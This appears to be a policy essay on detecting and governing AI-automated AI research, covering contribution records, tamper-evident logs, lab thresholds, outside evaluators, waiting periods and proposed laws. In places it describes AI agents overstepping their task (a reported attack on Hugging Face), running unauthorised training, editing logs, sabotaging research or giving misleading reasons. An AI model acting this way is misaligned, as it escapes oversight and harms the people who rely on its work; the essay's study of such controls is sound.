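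A narrow acceleration could be much harder to notice. The earliest signs would appear inside the laboratories, where training would need less compute for the same result and researchers would let AI make decisions they used to make themselves. Outsiders might notice that models of a given ability were getting cheaper faster than before, or that AI was solving more open problems in mathematics. They might also see the same models still making silly mistakes in ordinary office work, and wrongly conclude that rapid self-improvement was a long way off.

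Some dangerous abilities could still arrive early. Finding and exploiting a software flaw has a clear test, since the attack either works or doesn't. A model could therefore become a serious threat to computer systems while tests in fields that are harder to check showed little change. Those tests would also give less warning than usual if a narrow system found a much better way of learning, because several abilities might then improve together within one or two model generations. Cunningham and colleagues warn that sudden capability gains leave less time to put safeguards in place, and that a small technical lead could become a large gap in power between companies or countries.

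A growth spurt could instead cause a false alarm. Efficiency gains might accelerate for a year because agents had improved one part of training that used a lot of compute, then slow down once that part used little. The first months of such a spurt would look the same as the start of a lasting acceleration to a laboratory that tracked only the total gain. The laboratory could distinguish them sooner by checking where its gains came from and whether AI had begun to help with work it previously couldn't do.

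## Which records of AI-led development could be standardised

Outsiders have no regular way to find out where a laboratory's gains come from. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research institute RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) find no systematic reporting on how much of the research AI does, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how far improvements in models trace back to ideas from AI.

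Companies have published parts of this in their own terms. Anthropic's index covers the first item. For the second, OpenAI reported that its coding agents' share of research compute grew 100-fold, but it didn't report the share itself, which could have risen from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent. No laboratory regularly reports the third item, which bears most directly on recursive self-improvement. It can't be worked out from company totals, because someone has to record where the idea came from each time a model or its training code changes. Two levels of record could therefore be standardised, one for each change and one for each laboratory.

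### One record for each change

Agents make far too many small edits for each to have its own file. A better unit is the "contribution", which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) defines as a meaningful piece of work that a person or team answers for and that changes the organisation's products or beliefs. A new dataset, a finished experiment or a change to a training recipe would count, even if it took hundreds of agent runs.

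The table shows what a record of one contribution might look like. It is an illustration, and everything in it is invented.

| Field | Entry | Filled in by |
|---|---|---|
| Request | An engineer asks why the model stops halfway through long tasks | Chat log |
| Proposal | Raise the share of long tasks in reinforcement learning from 10 to 20 per cent | Agent |
| Agent | Model M7, in internal use since 3 March. It may start trial runs but not alter the main run | Access system |
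| Starting point | Fingerprints of the parent model's weights and of the training code | Version control |
| Data | 12,000 practice tasks, 9,000 of them written by M7 | Data store |
| Compute | 6,000 chip-hours for trial runs, 900 for running the agent | Job scheduler |
| Trials | 14 variants, each tested on its own random sample of 500 tasks | Job scheduler |
| Result | Best variant 44 per cent, unchanged version 41 per cent, graded by M7 | Test system |
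| Approval | The same engineer, 11 minutes after the agent's summary arrived, without opening the code | Review system |
| Descendants | M8, in internal use since 9 June, and M8 Small, trained on M8's answers | Model register |

A fingerprint here is a short code that a program computes from a file. If anyone alters the file, the code no longer matches.

An auditor could first determine whose idea the change was. The engineer noticed the problem and the agent chose the fix, so the change belongs in a separate category between human ideas and AI ideas. A laboratory with thousands of such records could add up the gains in each category and report the figure missing from RAND's list.

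The auditor could also see that the change may not have worked. With 500 tasks, chance moves each score by about 2.2 points in either direction. The winning variant gained three points, but if all 14 variants had made no difference, the best would still have beaten the unchanged version by almost four points on average. The winner needs another test on fresh tasks. Someone who saw only the final comparison wouldn't know that the gain could be due to chance in this way, so the record has to include the trials that failed.

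The grading is suspect too, because M7 proposed the change, wrote most of the practice tasks and marked the answers. Sarma and colleagues warn that research agents have insider access to a laboratory's code, data and models, and that someone who compromised an agent could subtly influence later systems. If M7 turned out to be compromised, the laboratory could search its records for every change M7 proposed and every result it graded, then trace the later models that depended on them. Without such records, it would have to suspect every model it had trained since 3 March.

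The dates give the generation time, 14 weeks from M7 to M8. A series of these intervals would show whether generations are getting shorter, which matters a great deal in Toby Ord's analysis of how explosive growth could become.

However, the auditor couldn't tell whether the engineer understood the change. The eleven minutes and the unopened file suggest that the engineer didn't. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person must approve the output for work to count as led by Claude in Anthropic's index, but doesn't have to understand it, so someone has to ask approvers what they understood. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

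### Figures for each laboratory

Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories for the figures that would show whether the self-improvement loop is above the threshold. The largest gaps in these figures are how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside laboratories; how laboratories divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running models; and direct measures of AI's contribution, such as the share of technical advances it produced.

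The spending share of AI agents can make a large difference. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency, staff and experimental compute all triple each year, while compute for running research agents grows tenfold. The table uses the upper estimate from 2023, in which one index point is equivalent to 35 per cent more copies of a model.

| | Agents take 5% of research spending | Agents take 30% |
|---|---|---|
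| Yearly growth in research effort | 3.2-fold | 4.3-fold |
| Gain in effort needed per index point | 16% | 20% |
| Gain in effort from one index point | 1.5% | 9% |
| Strength of the loop (threshold is 1) | 0.09 | 0.44 |

A laboratory could take this share from its own accounts.

Cunningham and colleagues also want headcounts that separate researchers from engineers, the training compute of models made since 2024, and spending on data. Total research spending would also help, but only with a price index that the laboratory builds itself, because compute gets cheaper quickly and wages don't. Estimates of efficiency at several model sizes would show whether new algorithms mostly help large models. Tests on real training problems could show what an extra dollar buys when spent on agents, people or mixed teams.

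*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures, several of which concern human oversight. Its main concern is the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work to check, or narrow it by giving people better tools and more time for checking. The paper rates each measure by how feasible it is to collect and how sensitive the result would be.

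| Measure | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| AI scores on research tasks | High | Low |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Low to moderate |
| Compute needed for a fixed level of performance | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| People, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
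| Share of staged sabotage that oversight catches | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Compute as a share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| Number and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Actions that AI may take, and the approval each needs | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Defects in AI-made work, by level of review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
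| Attempts by AI to subvert real research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Division of compute between activities | Moderate to high | High |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |

Surveys and test scores are the least sensitive measures to disclose, but they are weak evidence about what happens in real projects. The division of compute would largely answer RAND's second question, and companies already track compute closely to control costs, but it is among the figures they least want to share. None of the 14 measures counts the improvements that came from AI ideas. The closest is a survey on whether AI supplied the options people chose from in decisions such as launching a training run. Records of individual changes would make it possible to count those improvements.

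Chan and colleagues warn that many of their measures lag behind events, and that a small change in a measure can accompany a large change in the pace of research. For example, if AI takes over the last 5 per cent of the work, the automated share rises by only five percentage points, but human work no longer limits the speed of research.

### What existing rules and standards cover

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, a legal category that includes software for hiring and border control, to be able to log events automatically while they operate. Building the next language model isn't on the list of high-risk uses, and the Act exempts research and development on models that have not yet reached the market or gone into service. Bodkin and colleagues argue that any rule that takes effect at public release has the same gap, because laboratories use their newest models internally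 first.

Two standards in preparation would support Article 12. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, describes common requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, according to ISO. Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that it had reached its final draft, and ISO has listed it as in the last steps before publication. The European edition is planned for June 2027, according to CEN's entry *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*. The other standard is a purely European draft that went out for comment in May 2026, according to CEN's *prEN 18229-1*.

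According to VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, the European draft includes choosing which events to log, monitoring a product after release, and special provisions for identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric traits. A typical event would be a change in sensor values or performance. These topics concern a system in use, so to record AI-led development, a laboratory would have to add the proposal, the failed trials, the parent model and its descendants. It could still borrow a common format for describing events, which would make logs from different companies easier to compare.

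CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the first finished standard in support of the Act deals with quality management. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates covering model development under ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard. But Bodkin and colleagues note that its audits check whether management processes exist, which is very different from checking what an agent did to a particular training run.

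California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act comes closer to covering the research itself. Chan and colleagues report that it requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. The resulting documents describe the company's approach but don't log individual changes. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that Congress require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated AI research and to report incidents.

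The most useful technical tools come from software engineering. Under SLSA, a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation, the system that builds a program signs a statement listing the source code and other inputs it used. Similar signed statements could link a model to its code, data and parent weights. SPDX, a format for listing the components of software, has fields for a model's training data and settings. Both are voluntary, and both work well for showing what went into a finished product, but neither was designed to record who thought of a change or how many variants failed. Chan and colleagues mention Agent Trace, a standard that the programming-tools company Cursor proposed for labelling AI-generated code. Such labels would help, but the person or AI that wrote the code may not have had the idea behind it.

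Identifiers for agents are less mature. In 2024 Alan Chan and others proposed giving each running instance of an AI system an ID, which people could use to look up the model behind it and any past incidents. Companies already issue credentials to ordinary programs, but no standard for agents has been widely adopted. For research records, an ID would have to cover the model version, the scaffold and the person on whose behalf the agent acts. It would also have to still work when agents delegate tasks, since one agent may start fifty others and pass on only part of its task.

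### Secrecy, volume and tampering

A full record of a change to a training run could reveal the method to a competitor, a concern that also motivated Anthropic's redactions in METR's report. But many of the record's fields are harmless if the method is left out. An outsider could learn that an agent proposed a change, that the trials used 6,000 chip-hours and that one person approved it, without learning what the change was.

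Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the sensitive totals confidentially to governments, which could publish figures for the whole industry. With so few frontier laboratories, these figures would still reveal information about competitors. If three companies report and a government publishes the average, each company can use its own number to work out the average of the other two. Publishing late or in broad ranges would help, but it would tell the public less.

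The volume of AI-written code is a separate problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, makes 2.6 million public code changes a week on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Bodkin and colleagues found that output had risen in leading open-source AI projects while people wrote fewer review comments per line of code. Accounts that run many automated agents received far fewer comments per line still.

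Machines can fill in most of a record, however, and Chan and colleagues point out that AI leaves much fuller traces of its work than people do. Auditors can then read a sample. If 2 per cent of records contained a serious fault, a random sample of 150 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Sampling therefore works well for detecting habits, such as engineers approving changes without reading them. It is nearly useless against a single act of sabotage, because if only one record in 10,000 were bad, a sample of 150 would have a 1.5 per cent chance of including it. Auditors would instead have to read every change that affects the largest training runs.

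An agent that can edit training code may also be able to edit the log. The usual defence is to have a separate system write the log where no agent can change it, and to include in each entry a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one. If someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The company could still alter an entry and recalculate all the later fingerprints, so it would deposit the latest fingerprint with an outside body each week. This also helps with secrecy, because the fingerprint can be used to check that the records haven't changed but doesn't reveal their contents to the outside body.

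None of this ensures that an entry was true when it was recorded. The last column of the example matters here because there is no reason to expect the job scheduler to misreport chip-hours, whereas the agent's account of its own proposal is only a claim. Chan and colleagues warn that models can give misleading reasons or make them up afterwards.

Missing entries are harder to catch than false ones. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, recommends tools that detect internal agents seriously misusing compute, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs. Records would make it possible to compare logged computing with the chips' own counters. If a month's entries add up to 9.2 million chip-hours and the counters show 9.6 million, about 4 per cent of the computing is unexplained. A small hidden run would still be hard to distinguish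 from ordinary errors in the count.

### Measures that become targets, and words that differ

Once a figure affects a company's reputation or legal duties, the company has a reason to influence it. A high share of research done by AI may impress investors, but Chan and colleagues expect that some companies might understate their share for fear of government intervention. They could do so without outright lying. An engineer could paste an agent's idea into a message and submit it as a human proposal, or split one human change into twenty small ones so that people seem to do more of the work.

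Several measures together are harder to manipulate than one. A laboratory that claimed little automation would have to explain why its agents used a growing share of compute and why its researchers spent their time reviewing AI's output. Mismatches between measures can have innocent explanations. Compute may take a larger share of spending because chips cost more, and headcount may even rise as automation spreads, because people become more valuable while a few essential tasks still need them. An auditor would treat a mismatch as a reason to examine the underlying records.

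Even honest records are hard to compare when they define terms differently. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a shared vocabulary of more than 60 research tasks in six categories. O\*NET is an American government database of about 1,000 occupations, but its entry for computer scientists is too vague for this purpose.

Epoch AI's scale of automation, which Anthropic's index uses, still leaves room for judgement. In the invented example, the agent did most of the work from a short request, so one rater might choose level 4, where AI leads. Another might choose level 3 because the engineer had already spotted the problem. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective" and says that a list based on how people work today could miss ways AI might do research differently.

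Companies could measure how much raters disagree by having their own raters and an outside organisation grade the same hundred records. If the two sets of grades differed on a quarter of the records, a five-point gap between two companies would mean very little. Chan and colleagues also suggest hiring outside organisations to collect some of the data under one protocol.

Most fields in the example need no such agreement. Two companies can disagree about what "leads" means and still record the model version, the chip-hours, the number of trials and the name of the approver in the same way. A standard could start with those fields. If the definition of "leads" changed later, each company could recalculate its old figures from the stored records, which it couldn't do if it had kept only the percentages.

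## Thresholds, approvals and outside checks

Records of AI-led research change nothing unless somebody has to act on them. A rule that turns a measurement into a decision has four parts:

- a threshold, such as research going twice as fast as before
- a duty that takes effect above it, such as an outside review
- a person or body with the authority to stop the work
- a condition for starting it again

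Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published thresholds for AI-led research, but they measure different things and attach different duties to them.

### Three companies' thresholds

The most detailed definition is in the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026. The table's entries for OpenAI come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and those for Google DeepMind come from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

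| Company | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or automation doubles the pace of progress | More security, monitoring and reporting, with a delay only in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Stricter security |
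| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a model generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has sped up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Stronger protection of model weights, and a safety case before large-scale internal use |
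| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | The same, with stricter security |

If AI tripled the pace of progress at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the first two would have crossed a threshold for speed, but OpenAI would be well short of its own threshold of five times the pace. OpenAI has set the firmest consequence for crossing a threshold, but it applies only to the highest one. The company also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

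### What Anthropic counts as dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's test is whether its models' overall capabilities are improving, or will soon improve, twice as fast as it would expect without much help from AI. The new rate must also be double the fastest rate that Anthropic sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. Automation must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster acceleration.

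Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that it has been difficult to put into practice. The July revision addressed the case where progress without AI would have fallen to half its old rate because ideas were running out, but AI kept it at the old rate. AI would then have doubled the rate compared with progress without AI, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because progress might continue at the same rate. This makes sense for detecting the start of runaway improvement, but it also means that a laboratory could come to rely on AI for half of its progress before any of the duties took effect.

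Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to log and analyse all critical development work, test its models' behaviour more thoroughly and fund ambitious security projects. It must get an outside review if a risk report covers a model above the threshold and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge the report's conclusions.

Anthropic promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. It could therefore resume work once a rival caught up, even if the safety problem remained. It also promises to delay if all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are worse. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

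Anthropic's earlier policy was stricter. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that, until February 2026, the company had pledged to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model was safe. One executive defended the change by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were racing ahead.

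The chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer", a member of staff, make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must also approve the decision if the case for going ahead depends heavily on risks that other developers would create anyway.

### Has Anthropic crossed it?

METR's November estimate put Anthropic's pace at about twice the old one, right at the threshold. The same week, Anthropic said in its share-offering filing that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who quotes the filing, thinks METR's findings show that the company already has. Rodriguez reported that Anthropic had declared the threshold crossed, which is a stronger statement than the one Cotra quotes.

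Soon afterwards, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and decided that it did not trigger the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz disputes this in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, in his newsletter thezvi. METR's estimate refers to a newer internal model, and Mythos 5.2 is a variant of the one before it. But Mowshowitz considers the two so close in ability that Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out a doubling.

Anthropic's definition concerns the pace of the whole company, whereas a system card covers one model. A released model can fall below the threshold even if the company has crossed it with unreleased ones. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, but the policy sets no deadline for making that determination.

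A threshold also needs a rule for uncertain estimates. METR's estimate of the speedup ranges from well below twofold to well above it. The duties would apply now if Anthropic had to rule out a doubling to avoid them, but they might not if they required strong evidence of a doubling. Most of the duties involve monitoring and review, which are far less burdensome than a halt, so it seems reasonable to impose them on weaker evidence.

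### What an outside review found

In May 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's February argument that no model up to Claude Opus 4.6 posed more than a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. The review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, drew on material that Anthropic had not made public.

METR found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. The staff survey had flaws, and Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More seriously, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. By November, METR believed that something like this was happening at Anthropic.

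METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The review could improve Anthropic's reasoning, but it would have come too late to prevent harm if the conclusion had been wrong. METR also recommended better early indicators of AI progress.

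### Reviews that keep up with research

A three-month delay matters more when research is faster. The table shows how long the progress made between two reviews would have taken at the old pace. The last column assumes that effective compute grew tenfold a year at that pace.

| Pace | Quarterly review covers | Half-yearly review covers | Time for effective compute to quadruple |
|---|---|---|---|
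| Old pace | 3 months | 6 months | 7 months |
| Twice as fast | 6 months | 1 year | 3.6 months |
| Ten times as fast | 2.5 years | 5 years | 22 days |

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days. If AI progress became ten times faster, those 30 days would bring as much progress as ten months did before.

A laboratory could instead schedule reviews according to how much its models have improved. Anthropic's 2024 policy partly did this by requiring a full assessment after effective compute had quadrupled, or after six months of improvements made without a new training run. Each review would then cover a similar amount of change. But if progress became ten times faster, reviewers would have about three weeks for work that used to take seven months. They would probably need help from AI, which might share the faults they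 were looking for. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, already includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

### Approvals, budgets and waiting periods

Controls that a laboratory sets up in advance don't depend on a reviewer noticing a problem in time. Human approval works best for a few important decisions, such as starting a large training run, letting a new model do research, giving agents wider permissions, or changing the tests and monitors used to check those agents.

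If an expert needs two days to understand each decision, a team of five can handle about 12 a week. Once agents produce 120 a week, the laboratory must hire many more experts, slow the research or let people approve changes they don't understand. Competition makes the last option tempting, so the approver shouldn't also be responsible for the project's deadline. A second approver helps only if the two examine the evidence separately. Two people who each miss half of all faults would together miss a quarter, but if both rely on the same agent's summary, they will tend to miss the same faults.

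Under a compute limit, agents can run small experiments freely but need approval for large ones. The limit has to apply to the combined compute of all the agents working on a request, since one agent could otherwise divide a large run among fifty others. Access limits can prevent an agent that proposes a change from editing the test used to evaluate that change. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, the whole industry also restrict what employees, including the chief executive, can do with internal models.

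Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced at the end of November that the company will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future AI more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait may become longer. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days for legislation, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

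Researchers can still use the previous model while they wait. If the new one makes research 10 per cent faster, they lose about a day and a half of work over a 14-day wait. If it makes research five times as fast, they lose 56 days of work at the previous model's speed. The rule therefore delays research most after a big jump in ability, when extra time for testing is most valuable.

A waiting period also sets a minimum time between generations if each new model has to help build the next. In Ord's analysis, such a minimum rules out infinite growth. If training took no time, though, a 14-day wait would still allow 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait would allow four.

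In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that, once recursive self-improvement takes off, six more generations might reach the level of capability that worries him. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, while six 90-day waits would add about a year and a half. The rule also leaves Anthropic to decide which research is "aimed at" greater capability, even though some work, such as better debugging tools, helps with both safety and capability.

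### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear and railway industries have long used safety cases. Anthropic's August risk report takes a similar form. In it, Anthropic argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that known misalignment will probably do little harm, and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. Critics can challenge each claim separately. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes.

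Before a training run, there is no finished model to test, so a safety case has to rely on smaller models, the planned data and the controls around the run. The laboratory would therefore need a second safety case before letting the new model do research. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a similar idea from Amodei: once a model reached a set capability, it could advance further only if there were evidence of specific safety properties.

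Anthropic says that third parties should ideally decide whether each frontier developer's argument is good enough, but for now Anthropic's own executives judge the company's case. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be, so approving models one at a time could legitimize unsafe development. Their objection applies most strongly to a case written before training, because the evidence is weakest then.

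### Embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators working inside a laboratory can examine a training run in progress. Under terms Amodei proposed in September, they would have continuing access to offices, systems and internal risk assessments. They could investigate incidents and publish their findings, subject to limited restrictions for confidentiality and security. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had employee-like access at Anthropic since mid-October.

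Thezvi says the laboratories have given evaluators less access than employees have, to protect their intellectual property. The same concern limits what can be published, as the redactions in METR's November assessment showed. The public may therefore have to trust the evaluators instead of the company, which is an improvement only if the evaluators are independent.

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, claims that the organisations likely to do outside evaluations have financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Anthropic excludes organisations with a financial interest in the company from outside reviews of its risk reports, along with individual reviewers who have a financial interest or close personal relationships there. But a company can stop inviting evaluators, and they have no power to stop a training run. A law could guarantee their access and require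 a regulator to respond to their warnings.

### Laws that reach inside the laboratory

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. But one of its recitals exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It is debatable whether research on the next commercial model counts as essential to a product.

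California's law covers internal use more directly. Large developers must send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law does not give the state power to block a training run.

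New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles the Californian law and requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, an article in The Decoder, describes both laws and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency bills that Anthropic supported. Disclosure can warn officials about a dangerous internal model, but they need separate legal authority to stop its use.

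The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Six companies signed it in September, but it is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported that month in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

Amodei's proposed legislation would go much further. Developers would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block either step through a defined administrative process. States could set stricter rules, and complying with the federal law would not protect companies from lawsuits.

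A company could still do little more than such a law strictly requires. Thezvi notes that Anthropic already keeps a separate compliance framework for the California law alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Reports could also be too infrequent. In June, Anthropic suggested risk reports at least every six months, but if AI progress doubled in speed, six months would bring as much progress as a year did before.

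### The argument over pacing

Slower development would give all of these checks more time. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, and that companies had to slow it down so that risk prevention could keep up. He was also alarmed by an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although the attack had nothing to do with their assigned task. The case for slowing down doesn't require self-sustaining acceleration, because reviewers have half as much time per advance even if the pace only doubles and then stays constant.

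In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains why he still wants to build AI. He believes the danger depends largely on how people build and govern it, and that a leading company can push its rivals to adopt safer practices. He admits that leading gives a company more influence but also speeds up the whole field. He now proposes legislation on risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement and the overall pace of AI.

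Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Punto Informatico reports that the delay moves the start to January 2027 and that the company has found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems so far. The delay shows that a company can slow down a little without waiting for its rivals.

Amodei rejects a complete pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that people can build it safely. thezvi replies that the worry about authoritarian states applies to a pause that China doesn't join, and asks whether Amodei would support one that included everybody. If he would not, his case has to rest on the benefits and on his confidence in safety, and the essay gives little argument for that confidence.

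Other critics want stricter measures. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI says that nothing in the proposal would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal rules exist.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will lobby for it. He says the only federal bill the company has supported would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. He proposes writing the bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic backs it, which is a good test.

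Verification is the hardest practical problem. Amodei cites arms treaties as a model, but the New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that those treaties limited missiles, which satellites can count. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. Within one country, evaluators and compute records could reveal the difference, but rival governments would have to grant each other similar access. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Fist and Khan report in *Should we pace AI self improvement* that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies have called for an international effort to develop verification tools.

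Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September proposal. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back.

Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate after the November elections. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even a united party would need about 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin thinks mandatory incident reports to Congress and protection for whistleblowers might attract that much support. Both could give legislators more information about what happens inside the laboratories, though neither would slow research.
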